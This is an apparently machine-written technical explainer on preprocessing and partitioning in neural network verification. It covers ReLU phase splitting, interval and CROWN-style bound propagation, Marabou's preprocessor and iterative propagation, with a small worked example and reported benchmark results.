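# Preprocessing and partitioning techniques for neural network verification queries

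## Verification queries and what makes them expensive

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that tries to prove facts about a trained network for every input in some region. The region usually contains infinitely many points, so testing cannot cover it. Earlier certification work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system simulated 1.5 million encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged such testing insufficient for a neural-network version of the system because faults can lie between any two tested points. The running time of a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons whose behaviour it cannot settle in advance. Preprocessing (simplifying the problem before the search) and partitioning (cutting it into parts) are the usual ways to limit that growth.

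### The query

A verification query has three parts: a network, a region of inputs, and the negation of the property to be proved. The solver searches for an input in the region whose output violates the property. If it finds one, the answer is SAT, for "satisfiable", and the input is a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the answer is UNSAT, and the property holds everywhere in the region. VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, follows the same convention. Each specification file defines the counterexamples, so proving the file unsatisfiable proves the property (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

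The input region is most often a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each input. A common property is local robustness, meaning the network assigns the same label to a given input and to every input that differs from it by at most δ in each coordinate. The negation of this property is a list of alternatives, one for each other label the network might assign. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues note in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) that a solver that accepts only conjunctions of constraints can check such alternatives one at a time. With ten labels, this means nine separate checks before any partitioning technique is applied.

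A sound verifier never proves a false property. A complete one always reaches SAT or UNSAT given enough time, whereas an incomplete one may return "unknown". Soundness matters more, and VNN-COMP's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 150.

### ReLU phases and a small example

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result z. The most common activation function in verification work is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and outputs z unchanged. It is inactive when z is negative and outputs 0. (At z = 0 the two cases agree.) The weighted sums give linear constraints, which are easy to solve, so all the difficulty comes from the change in ReLU's slope at zero.

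Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and a1 = ReLU(z1)
- z2 = x1 − x2 and a2 = ReLU(z2)
- output y = a1 + a2

The property is that y stays below 2.75, so the query is whether the square contains an input with y ≥ 2.75. Each of the two neurons has two phases, giving four phase patterns. Within each pattern the network is linear, so y reaches its maximum at a corner of the part of the square where that pattern applies.

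| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Where in the square | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| inactive | inactive | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 2. The property therefore holds with 0.75 to spare, and the answer is UNSAT.

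A solver can skip some of this enumeration if it already has bounds on the neurons. A neuron's bounds are a lower and an upper limit that z provably stays within over the whole region. If the lower limit is at least zero, the neuron is always active, and if the upper limit is at most zero, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and the solver can replace it with a linear function. A neuron whose bounds lie on both sides of zero is unstable. Here z1 and z2 both range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. N unstable neurons allow up to 2^N patterns.

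Suppose the network also has a second layer with a single neuron, z3 = y − 2.75 and a3 = ReLU(z3). Since y lies between 0 and 2, z3 lies between −2.75 and −0.75, and the neuron is inactive for every input in the square. But a solver can treat the neuron as stable only if its bounds prove this. If it uses only the bounds a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≤ 2, it can conclude only that y ≤ 4 and z3 ≤ 1.25, because those bounds don't capture the fact that a1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1) and a2 only at (1, −1). The solver must then treat the third neuron as unstable and consider eight patterns, four of which no input can produce. N therefore depends on the network, the region and the quality of the bounds, and only the bounds can be improved without changing the query.

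### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding a query of this kind is NP-complete for ReLU networks. In an NP problem, every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time on every instance, and most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

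Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. The first gap was that Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as evidence, without showing that some counterexample always has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange use the phase pattern instead. Guessing the phase of every neuron leaves a linear program (the task of finding a point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities), which polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

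The other half of the proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, all of which must be true, and each clause is true if at least one of its three literals is true. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is a classic NP-complete problem. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which equals 1 if at least one literal is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The query is whether the sum of these expressions can equal the number of clauses, so it is SAT exactly when the formula has a solution. This requires the literals to be 0 or 1, but network inputs are real numbers. Katz and colleagues added a component to restrict the inputs, but it accepted every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

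They also showed that the problem remains hard under severe restrictions. It is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number. Simple restrictions on architecture therefore won't make verification easy in general.

The result concerns only the worst case, so practical queries may be easier. The hard instances are networks built to encode formulas, and they need not resemble a trained network on a narrow region. These constructions also use at least one input per variable of the formula, so they do not cover networks with a fixed number of inputs, such as five. Sälzer and Lange use the same argument to show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, because the number of patterns is then bounded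 too. Stable neurons are linear over the region, so only the number of unstable neurons has to stay small.

### Three kinds of complete solver

The first kind borrows from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a check that the choices made so far are arithmetically consistent. Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows them to violate the ReLU constraint temporarily, and repairs violations as it goes. It splits the query into an active and an inactive case only when a neuron has needed five repairs, and many neurons never reach that point. Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the solver now uses a different procedure by default, DeepSoI, which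 minimises the total violation of the ReLU constraints, and that it recomputes neuron bounds at every new state of the search.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) solvers handle linear constraints in which some variables may take only integer values. The encoding gives each unstable ReLU a variable restricted to 0 or 1 that records its phase, along with a few inequalities whose constants come from the neuron's bounds. A general-purpose commercial solver such as Gurobi then solves the encoded problem, which lets verification tools benefit from decades of existing engineering. Marabou has a mode that preprocesses the query and hands it to Gurobi. Its developers justify this mode by noting that Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different problems.

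The third kind combines branch and bound with bound propagation, which computes bounds layer by layer without calling an optimisation solver. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the loop for proving that some function of the inputs is positive on a box. The verifier constructs a linear function that lies below the true one everywhere on the box and computes its minimum, which is easy for a linear function. If the minimum is positive, the property is proved on that box. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box into pieces and repeats the process on each. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The alpha-beta-CROWN developers argue that SMT and MIP methods, which compete with theirs, scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware. Their tool took first place in VNN-COMP 2025, though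 NeuralSAT, an SMT-style solver, came second and PyRAT, which ran without a graphics processor, came third.

The three kinds of solver overlap. For smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN uses a MIP formulation with bounds from its own propagation, while Marabou by default computes bounds with a CROWN-type method. All three kinds compute bounds and split whatever the bounds leave undecided.

### The ACAS Xu networks

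Much of the evidence on cost comes from the networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft to turn or hold course. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware, and then explored neural networks as a replacement. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and they take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all, and five outputs that score the possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

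Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and the set was still among the VNN-COMP benchmarks in 2025. The benchmark is small by current standards, and its networks have unusually few inputs. Image-processing networks can have thousands, so a technique that splits the input region may look better on ACAS Xu than it would elsewhere.

With 300 neurons, the theoretical maximum is 2^300 phase patterns, or about 10^90. Reluplex explored far fewer, and its deepest chain of nested splits was 69. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed the phase of all the others. In a separate test on eight simple satisfiable queries, Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. According to its logs, it got stuck whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The comparison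 probably understates Gurobi's performance, since the encoding used one very large constant throughout instead of each neuron's own bounds.

Queries over larger input regions can take much longer to verify. Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around one input point at five values of δ on the same network. The proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05, 4,344 at 0.075 and 14,560 at 0.1, so a box ten times as wide in each direction took about 2,400 times as long. One of the ten properties, whose region covers nearly the whole input space, timed out on the only network they tried it on.

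### Counting the cost

For a query that the solver works through to the end, the total cost is

total cost = preprocessing time + number of subqueries × average cost of a subquery

where a subquery is any part that the solver works on, including the parts that it later has to split again. An UNSAT answer needs every part to be UNSAT. A SAT query can stop at the first counterexample, so there the formula is only an upper limit.

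The Reluplex measurements suggest that running time depends more on the number of splits than on the time each split takes. Splits averaged between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds in nine of the ten groups of finished ACAS Xu runs, while the number of splits varied far more. One property, about a distant and much slower intruder, needed roughly 37,000 splits per network on the 41 networks where the run finished. Another, about an intruder approaching head-on from a narrow range of distances, needed about 1,240. The first took 14 times as long per network, even though each split took less time.

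This is why spending time before the search can be worthwhile. Proving one more neuron stable halves the worst-case number of patterns, but it may save no time if the solver would never have split on that neuron. Splitting increases the number of subqueries in the hope that their average solving time falls by more. This can fail: Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues observed that for many possible splits, at least one of the two parts took about as long as the original query, or longer.

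The formula gives processor time, the total time spent working across all processors. Elapsed time is how long the user waits, and it can differ between two splits that use the same processor time. Wu and colleagues give the example of a query that a solver could split on either of two neurons. One choice produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and the other produces parts that take 150 and 160. Both use 310 seconds of processor time, but on two processors the first split finishes after 300 seconds and the second after 160. Adding more processors doesn't speed up the first split unless the solver splits the 300-second part again.

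## Bounding neuron values by propagation

Bound propagation works layer by layer from the input region and requires the least computation of any way to find bounds that prove a neuron stable. It is sound as long as the implementation accounts for rounding errors. If the output bounds already rule out a violation, the query is UNSAT and no search is needed. The methods below differ mainly in how much information they keep about the relations between neurons.

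### Intervals

Interval propagation stores two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a neuron computes z = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + b, and each x_j lies between l_j and u_j. Then z is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight at its lower limit. Writing w⁺ for max(w, 0) and w⁻ for min(w, 0), the limits are

upper limit of z = b + sum over j of (w_j⁺·u_j + w_j⁻·l_j)

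lower limit of z = b + sum over j of (w_j⁺·l_j + w_j⁻·u_j)

ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same two rules then apply to the next layer.

On the example network, where z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2], these rules give the same bound as before, y ≤ 4, which is too loose to prove that y stays below 2.75.

The bounds on z1 and z2 are exact, but the addition introduces error. An interval does not record which input produced its endpoint, so the addition combines the maximum of a1, which requires x2 = 1, with the maximum of a2, which requires x2 = −1. The error usually grows in deeper networks because each layer sums intervals that are already too wide.

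### Symbolic propagation

Symbolic propagation bounds each neuron from below and above with linear expressions in the inputs x1 and x2, rather than with two numbers. It carries these expressions forward and converts them to numbers only when it needs a limit.

The advantage of symbolic propagation is clearest on a smaller region, such as x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. There z1 and z2 both lie in [0, 1.5], so both neurons are always active. Interval propagation gives y ≤ 3. Symbolic propagation gives y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the property holds on this region. Interval propagation misses the cancellation of the x2 terms because it ignores that z1 and z2 both depend on x2.

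On the full square both neurons are unstable, so no single linear expression equals ReLU(z). The simplest form of symbolic propagation then replaces a1 and a2 each with the constant interval [0, 2], which again gives a limit of 4 on y.

### Backward linear propagation

A better treatment of an unstable ReLU places it between two straight lines. If z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends:

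a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The ReLU bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower bound a ≥ α·z is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) built the CROWN method on such lines in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. DeepPoly, which another group derived from program analysis theory, works in essentially the same way on ReLU networks. CROWN and DeepPoly are a single analysis in Marabou, one of seven that Wu and colleagues list for version 2.0.

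The method works backwards from the quantity it has to bound. For an upper limit on y, the steps are:

1. Write y as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable neuron's output by a line. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line, and if it is negative, use the lower line. Stable neurons need no approximation, because their output is exactly z or exactly 0.
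3. Replace each z by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain, then evaluate the result over the input box.

By the last step, the expression has the form c_1·x_1 + … + c_n·x_n + d. Each input appears only once, so the interval formula gives the exact maximum of this expression over the box. For a lower limit, the verifier swaps the two lines in step 2 and takes the minimum at the end.

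In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper lines are a1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 and a2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/2. Both coefficients in y = a1 + a2 are positive, so step 2 uses both upper lines:

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel as they did on the smaller region, and the upper limit on y falls from 4 to 3. This still does not prove y < 2.75. The upper limit on the extra neuron z3 = y − 2.75 falls from 1.25 to 0.25, so the neuron remains unstable by a small margin.

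The slope α of the lower line can be chosen. CROWN uses the slope that minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. This area, ((1 − α)·u² + α·l²)/2, is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and at α = 0 otherwise. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one, with slope u/(u − l).

Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules by the size of the perturbation each could certify as harmless. They used a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When the same limit applied to the change in each input value, CROWN certified perturbations 26% larger on average than the other rule did, but took 16.7 seconds instead of 9.0.

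The smallest area does not guarantee the best limit, though. In the example u equals |l|, so every slope leaves the same area and CROWN's rule picks 1 by default. For the difference a1 − a2, the second neuron has a negative coefficient and step 2 uses its lower line:

a1 − a2 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 − α·z2 = (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1

With α = 1, the maximum over the square is 3. Interval bounds are tighter here, because a1 ≤ 2 and a2 ≥ 0 give a1 − a2 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. Backward propagation with a poorly chosen slope can therefore be looser than even interval propagation.

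### Optimising the slope: α-CROWN

Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so a verifier can search for the slopes that make an upper limit as small as possible, or a lower limit as large as possible. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient descent, in a method now called α-CROWN. The verifier computes the limit and how it would change if each slope changed slightly. It then moves every slope a small step in the direction that improves the limit, and resets any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1. The search may miss the best slopes, but it can stop at any time because every set of slopes along the way gives a sound limit.

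For a1 − a2, the upper bound is 2α + 1 when α is at least 0.5. Starting from α = 1, each optimization step lowers the bound until it reaches the true maximum, 2, at α = 0.5. Smaller slopes also give 2. For a1 − a2 − x2, the upper bound is 1 + 2·|α − 0.5|, so only α = 0.5 gives the true maximum, 1. CROWN can choose only α = 0 or α = 1, and both give 2. Interval propagation gives 3 for the same expression.

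Optimising slopes does not tighten the upper bound on y itself. That bound stays at 3 because it depends only on the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

An LP solver can also use these lines, and it combines them optimally. If the hidden neurons' limits are held fixed, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same result as the LP. When the limits can change, α-CROWN can be tighter. The slopes used in earlier layers affect the limits of a neuron in a later layer, and those limits determine the neuron's upper line. α-CROWN can adjust all of these together, whereas an LP has to treat the limits as constants, because making them variables would make the constraints non-linear.

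In the example, better slopes in the first layer give the third neuron, in the second layer, a tighter relaxation. Changing the slope for the first two neurons from 1 to 0 raises the lower limit on y from −2 to 0, which narrows the range of z3 from [−4.75, 0.25] to [−2.75, 0.25]. The upper line for a3 then changes from 0.05·(z3 + 4.75) to (z3 + 2.75)/12. At an input where y = 0, a3 could reach 0.1 under the first line but must be 0 under the second.

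Xu and colleagues compared these methods on a trained network. An LP built on limits from unoptimised propagation gave a much tighter bound than propagation with its default slopes, but α-CROWN soon produced a tighter bound than the LP as it optimised those slopes. A second LP, built on the improved limits, was slightly tighter still. They report that computing a bound by propagation takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving an LP, because propagation can run entirely on a graphics processor.

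### Bounding neurons in groups

Neither changing the slopes nor solving an LP over the same lines can bring the upper bound on y below 3, because the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 1.5 satisfies every line for both neurons and gives y = 3. In the real network, a1 and a2 both equal 1 at that input. The lines allow each value to be 0.5 too high, and they allow both to be too high at once.

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that each cover several neurons. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe this as a limited form of cutting planes, which are inequalities that MIP solvers add to tighten a relaxation without removing any true solution. They found that leading verifiers timed out on some hard queries that a general MIP solver settled fairly quickly, and they identify the lack of cutting planes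 as a crucial reason.

Joint inequalities are difficult to use because there are so many possible groups of neurons. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (May 2026) proposed computing them for only a few neurons, and built the method into Marabou. After an ordinary DeepPoly pass, the method scores the unstable neurons with a measure adapted from the heuristics that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split. It picks the layer with the highest total score and computes joint inequalities for the two or three highest-scoring neurons there. An LP solver then narrows the neuron limits with the new inequalities included. The cycle repeats until nothing improves or it reaches a set number of rounds, which was ten in their experiments.

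For the example network, the two upper lines say that a1 − z1/2 ≤ 1 and a2 − z2/2 ≤ 1. Adding them gives (a1 − z1/2) + (a2 − z2/2) ≤ 2, which is the old limit y ≤ x1 + 2 in another form. The method looks for a smaller constant on the right. It bounds the left side separately for each combination of phases and keeps the loosest result:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Left side | Largest value on the square |
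|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | x2 | 1 |
| inactive | active | −x2 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | −x1 | 1 |

The constant is therefore 1, so y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2. The bound of 2 is the true maximum of y, and it proves the property. The calculation considers all four phase patterns, but only for the chosen pair, and yields one inequality that the solver can use for the rest of the query.

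The groups have to stay small because the number of combinations grows exponentially with group size. Each neuron in a group of d gets a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, and at least two coefficients must be non-zero, which leaves 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations. That is 4 for a pair, 20 for a group of three and 72 for a group of four.

Shmuel and Katz tested three versions of Marabou on 344 local robustness queries, with a limit of 14,100 seconds (just under four hours) per query. The networks were fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Several of them used LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The versions differed only in the first round of bound computation, which used one of three methods: DeepPoly alone, joint inequalities for selected neurons, or joint inequalities for groups covering nearly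 all unstable neurons.

| Activations (layers × neurons where uniform) | Queries | Solved, DeepPoly | Solved, selected neurons | Solved, nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
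| LeakyReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The selective version solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly alone, but 65 of those were on a single network. The version with joint inequalities almost everywhere took so long on preprocessing that it solved no queries on three networks. On another network, it solved all 36 queries while the selective version solved 29, so more joint inequalities can help if the solver has time to compute them.

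Shmuel and Katz also report a mean time of 619 seconds for the selective version against 751 for DeepPoly. Each mean covers only the queries that version solved, so the two means describe different sets of queries. On the 14 × 28 network, the selective version's mean was higher, at 1,321 seconds against 16, but three extra queries solved just before the timeout would be enough to explain that. The selective version was slower on many easy queries because DeepPoly alone was sufficient. The evidence is also narrow, because all the queries on four of the six networks concern the same image and the experiment includes no comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN.

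### Cost, tightness and reuse

Interval propagation takes about m·n² operations for a network with m layers of n neurons, because it uses each weight a fixed number of times. Symbolic propagation multiplies this by the number of inputs, since every expression has one coefficient per input. A backward pass for a single output also takes about m·n² operations, and Li and colleagues compare its running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

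That backward pass, however, needs bounding lines for every unstable neuron, and those lines depend on limits on the neuron's input. The tightest simple way to get these limits is to treat each hidden neuron in turn as the output and run a backward pass from it. For a network with m layers of n neurons and n outputs, Zhang and colleagues put CROWN's running time at the order of m·n³ for the last layer and m²·n³ in total, so most of the work goes into the hidden layers. In an ACAS Xu network, intervals are already exact for the 50 neurons of the first layer, which leaves 250 hidden neurons that each need a backward pass, while the property may need only one. The total is still manageable. In 2018, CROWN could process a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

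| Method | Upper limit on y | Upper limit on a1 − a2 − x2 | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | 3 | m·n² |
| Symbolic, constants at unstable neurons | 4 | 3 | m·n² × number of inputs |
| DeepPoly/CROWN, slope 1 | 3 | 2 | m²·n³ |
| α-CROWN | 3 | 1 | m²·n³ × number of gradient steps |
| Partial multi-neuron relaxation | 2 | 1 | DeepPoly, joint inequalities and LP solves |
| True maximum | 2 | 1 | |

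A verifier can sometimes finish sooner by computing looser bounds quickly and splitting the query into more parts. Xu and colleagues compared their α-CROWN verifier with BaBSR, which bounds each part of a query by solving an LP. On the easiest group of CIFAR-10 queries, where neither timed out, BaBSR examined an average of 585 parts in 522.5 seconds, while the α-CROWN verifier examined an average of 2,589 parts in 11.9 seconds. This works out to about 0.9 seconds per part for BaBSR and 5 milliseconds for the α-CROWN verifier. Part of that gain comes from bounding hundreds of parts at once on a graphics processor. LP and MIP solves can still be worthwhile for bounds that the solver will use many times.

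Verifiers also often compute the hidden-layer limits once, for the whole input region, and keep them, because they take a lot of computation. The limits stay valid after a split, since every part lies inside the original region. Alpha-beta-CROWN starts its branch-and-bound stage with the hidden-layer limits from its first, unsplit attempt. When Marabou recomputes bounds during the search, it uses only DeepPoly. Shmuel and Katz compute their joint inequalities only at the start, because recomputing them would take too long.

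Reusing limits stored before a split can lose much of the split's benefit. On the smaller region with x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5], the stored limits still put z1 and z2 in [−2, 2]. Both neurons therefore look unstable, and the upper lines give y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as before the split. Recomputing the limits shows that both neurons are active, so y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, which proves the property on this region. A verifier can recompute all the limits, or use less computation by clipping the stored ones to fit the new region.

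## Simplifying the query before the search

Identifying a stable neuron saves work only once the solver removes that neuron's ReLU constraint from the query. Marabou does this in a preprocessor that runs on every query before the search starts. The preprocessor treats the negated property and the network's equations alike, as parts of one set of constraints, so a limit on the output can narrow the limits on earlier neurons. The propagation methods described so far could not do this because they used only the network and the input region.

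### Marabou's preprocessor

The first rewrite adds a variable for each ReLU. For neuron 1 of the example, the preprocessor adds s1 = a1 − z1, with the limit s1 ≥ 0. This limit holds for every input because a ReLU's output is never smaller than its input. When the neuron is active, a1 equals z1, so s1 is 0. The solver can then split on the neuron by changing one limit. Setting s1 ≤ 0 gives the active case, and setting a1 ≤ 0 gives the inactive case. Without s1, the active case would need a new equation, a1 = z1.

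The simplex algorithm keeps the equations in a table called the tableau. A new equation forces it to recompute the tableau from scratch, whereas a new limit needs only a small update. In the 2024 description of Marabou 2.0, Wu and colleagues report that avoiding new equations cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half. They compare the engine with its earlier version but name no benchmark in the main text. Avoiding new equations also saves memory, because the solver no longer has to store the whole tableau at every split.

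Next, the preprocessor propagates bounds through all the constraints, in both directions, and repeats this as long as the limits keep narrowing. On the example query, which asks for an input in the square with y ≥ 2.75, the steps are:

1. Intervals from the inputs put z1 and z2 in [−2, 2] and a1 and a2 in [0, 2].
2. Since a1 + a2 must be at least 2.75 and a2 is at most 2, a1 must be at least 0.75. The same holds for a2.
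3. Only an active neuron can output 0.75 or more. Both ReLU constraints therefore become linear equations, a1 = z1 and a2 = z2, and z1 and z2 are at least 0.75 too.
4. Since x1 is at most 1, x1 + x2 ≥ 0.75 requires x2 ≥ −0.25, and x1 − x2 ≥ 0.75 requires x2 ≤ 0.25.
5. With x2 in this narrower range, z1 and z2 are at most 1.25, so y is at most 2.5. This contradicts y ≥ 2.75, and the answer is UNSAT.

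Interval arithmetic from the inputs alone could show only that y ≤ 4, but with the negated property included, it proves the property without any splits. A solver cannot reuse the resulting limits to check a different property, because neither neuron is stable over the whole square. Both are guaranteed to be active only at inputs that might violate this property.

The method works well here because only two neurons feed the output. Step 2 subtracts the upper limits of all the other neurons from 2.75. With 50 neurons in the layer, the result would usually be negative and give no information about any of them.

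Repeated propagation can also converge slowly. If the query required y ≥ 2.01 instead, each round would lower the upper limits on a1 and a2 by only 0.01, and the contradiction would take roughly a hundred rounds to appear. Marabou 1.0 already included this pass, and it could take up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure made the pass about 60 times faster in version 2.0 than in its predecessor, though they again name no benchmark in the main text. The speedup applies only to this pass, so a query that spent a tenth of its time there would finish only about 10% sooner.

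Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263, using one processor core per query. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. The two versions also differ in their search procedure and default bounding method, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from preprocessing.

Finally, the preprocessor merges variables it has found to be equal and removes those that have become constant. Suppose the query fixes x2 at 0, restricts x1 to [0.5, 1], and requires y ≥ 1.5. Then z1 and z2 both equal x1, and both neurons are active, so a1 and a2 also equal x1. Only x1 and y remain of the seven original variables, linked by y = 2·x1.

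Removing variables changes the numbering of the rest, so Marabou keeps a map from the old indices to the new ones. If the solver finds x1 = 0.8 and y = 1.6, the map recovers the value 0.8 for z1, z2, a1 and a2, and the preprocessor restores the constant x2 = 0. The user gets a counterexample in terms of the original network's variables.

### Properties with alternatives

A negated property that contains an "or" becomes one query for each alternative. For example, a robustness check with ten labels becomes nine queries, one for each wrong label. The original property holds only if all the queries are UNSAT.

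Negating a property turns "and" into "or" and "or" into "and". The property "y is below 2.75 and above −0.5" therefore needs two queries, one with y ≥ 2.75 and one with y ≤ −0.5. The second query takes almost no work because a1 and a2 are never negative. The property "a1 is below 1.5 or a2 is below 1.5" needs only one query, with a1 ≥ 1.5 and a2 ≥ 1.5.

An "or" in the description of the input region also multiplies the number of queries. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), VNN-COMP specification files allow alternatives in both the input and the output conditions. A robustness property over three separate boxes and ten labels could therefore produce 27 queries, nine for each box. Neuron limits computed from one box alone are valid for all nine of its queries, so a verifier can compute them once. Limits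 that also depend on the negated property, such as a1 ≥ 0.75 above, are valid for only one query.

A solver can also keep the alternatives in one query and branch on them during the search, as it does with ReLU phases. Wu and colleagues (2020) treat the two approaches as equivalent, since both give the same answer.

### Iterative propagation

Some neurons remain unstable after all the bound computations, even though one of their phases is impossible. Iterative propagation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the 2020 paper, looks for these neurons by calling the solver. Despite the similar name, it differs from the repeated bound propagation in the preprocessor.

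The algorithm goes through the unstable neurons one at a time. For each, it assumes the phase that covers the smaller part of the neuron's range, because that phase is more likely to be impossible, and runs the solver on the resulting query with a short time limit. If the answer is UNSAT, no counterexample has the neuron in that phase, so the algorithm fixes the neuron in the other phase. If the solver runs out of time, the neuron stays unfixed. Each newly fixed neuron can make the remaining ones easier to fix, so the algorithm repeats the process until a full pass fixes no more neurons.

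A SAT answer would also be a counterexample to the original query, since the assumption only narrows the search. The algorithm ignores this case because, in Wu and colleagues' experience, it arises only for very easy queries.

In the larger version of the example network, the third neuron is z3 = y − 2.75, and the query is about some later output. CROWN gives z3 an upper bound of 0.25, which leaves the neuron unstable. The active phase covers the smaller part of the range, so the algorithm assumes z3 ≥ 0. This is equivalent to y ≥ 2.75, which the preprocessor's bound propagation has already ruled out. The solver returns UNSAT, and the algorithm adds z3 ≤ 0 to the query. This fixes the neuron's output at 0 and reduces the number of phase patterns from eight to four.

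Neurons 1 and 2 each take both phases within the square, so neither can be fixed, however long the time limit, unless the later property excludes one of its phases.

Wu and colleagues tested the technique on 680 queries. They allowed eight processor cores and one hour per query, and two seconds for each attempt to fix a neuron. The queries covered ACAS Xu, MNIST classifiers and TinyTaxiNet, a pair of networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. In both columns of each pair below, Marabou split the input region for ACAS Xu queries and split on neurons for the others.

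| Networks | Queries | SAT solved, without | SAT solved, with | UNSAT solved, without | UNSAT solved, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 45 | 45 | 130 | 130 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 200 | 34 | 34 | 147 | 149 |
| MNIST | 300 | 22 | 20 | 181 | 184 |
| Total | 680 | 101 | 99 | 458 | 463 |

The technique solved a net three more of the 680 queries, all on the image networks. On ACAS Xu it solved no additional queries, and the total time for the 45 satisfiable queries rose from 4,884 to 8,419 seconds. A solver may need only one lucky guess to answer a satisfiable query, so time spent ruling out phases beforehand is easily wasted.

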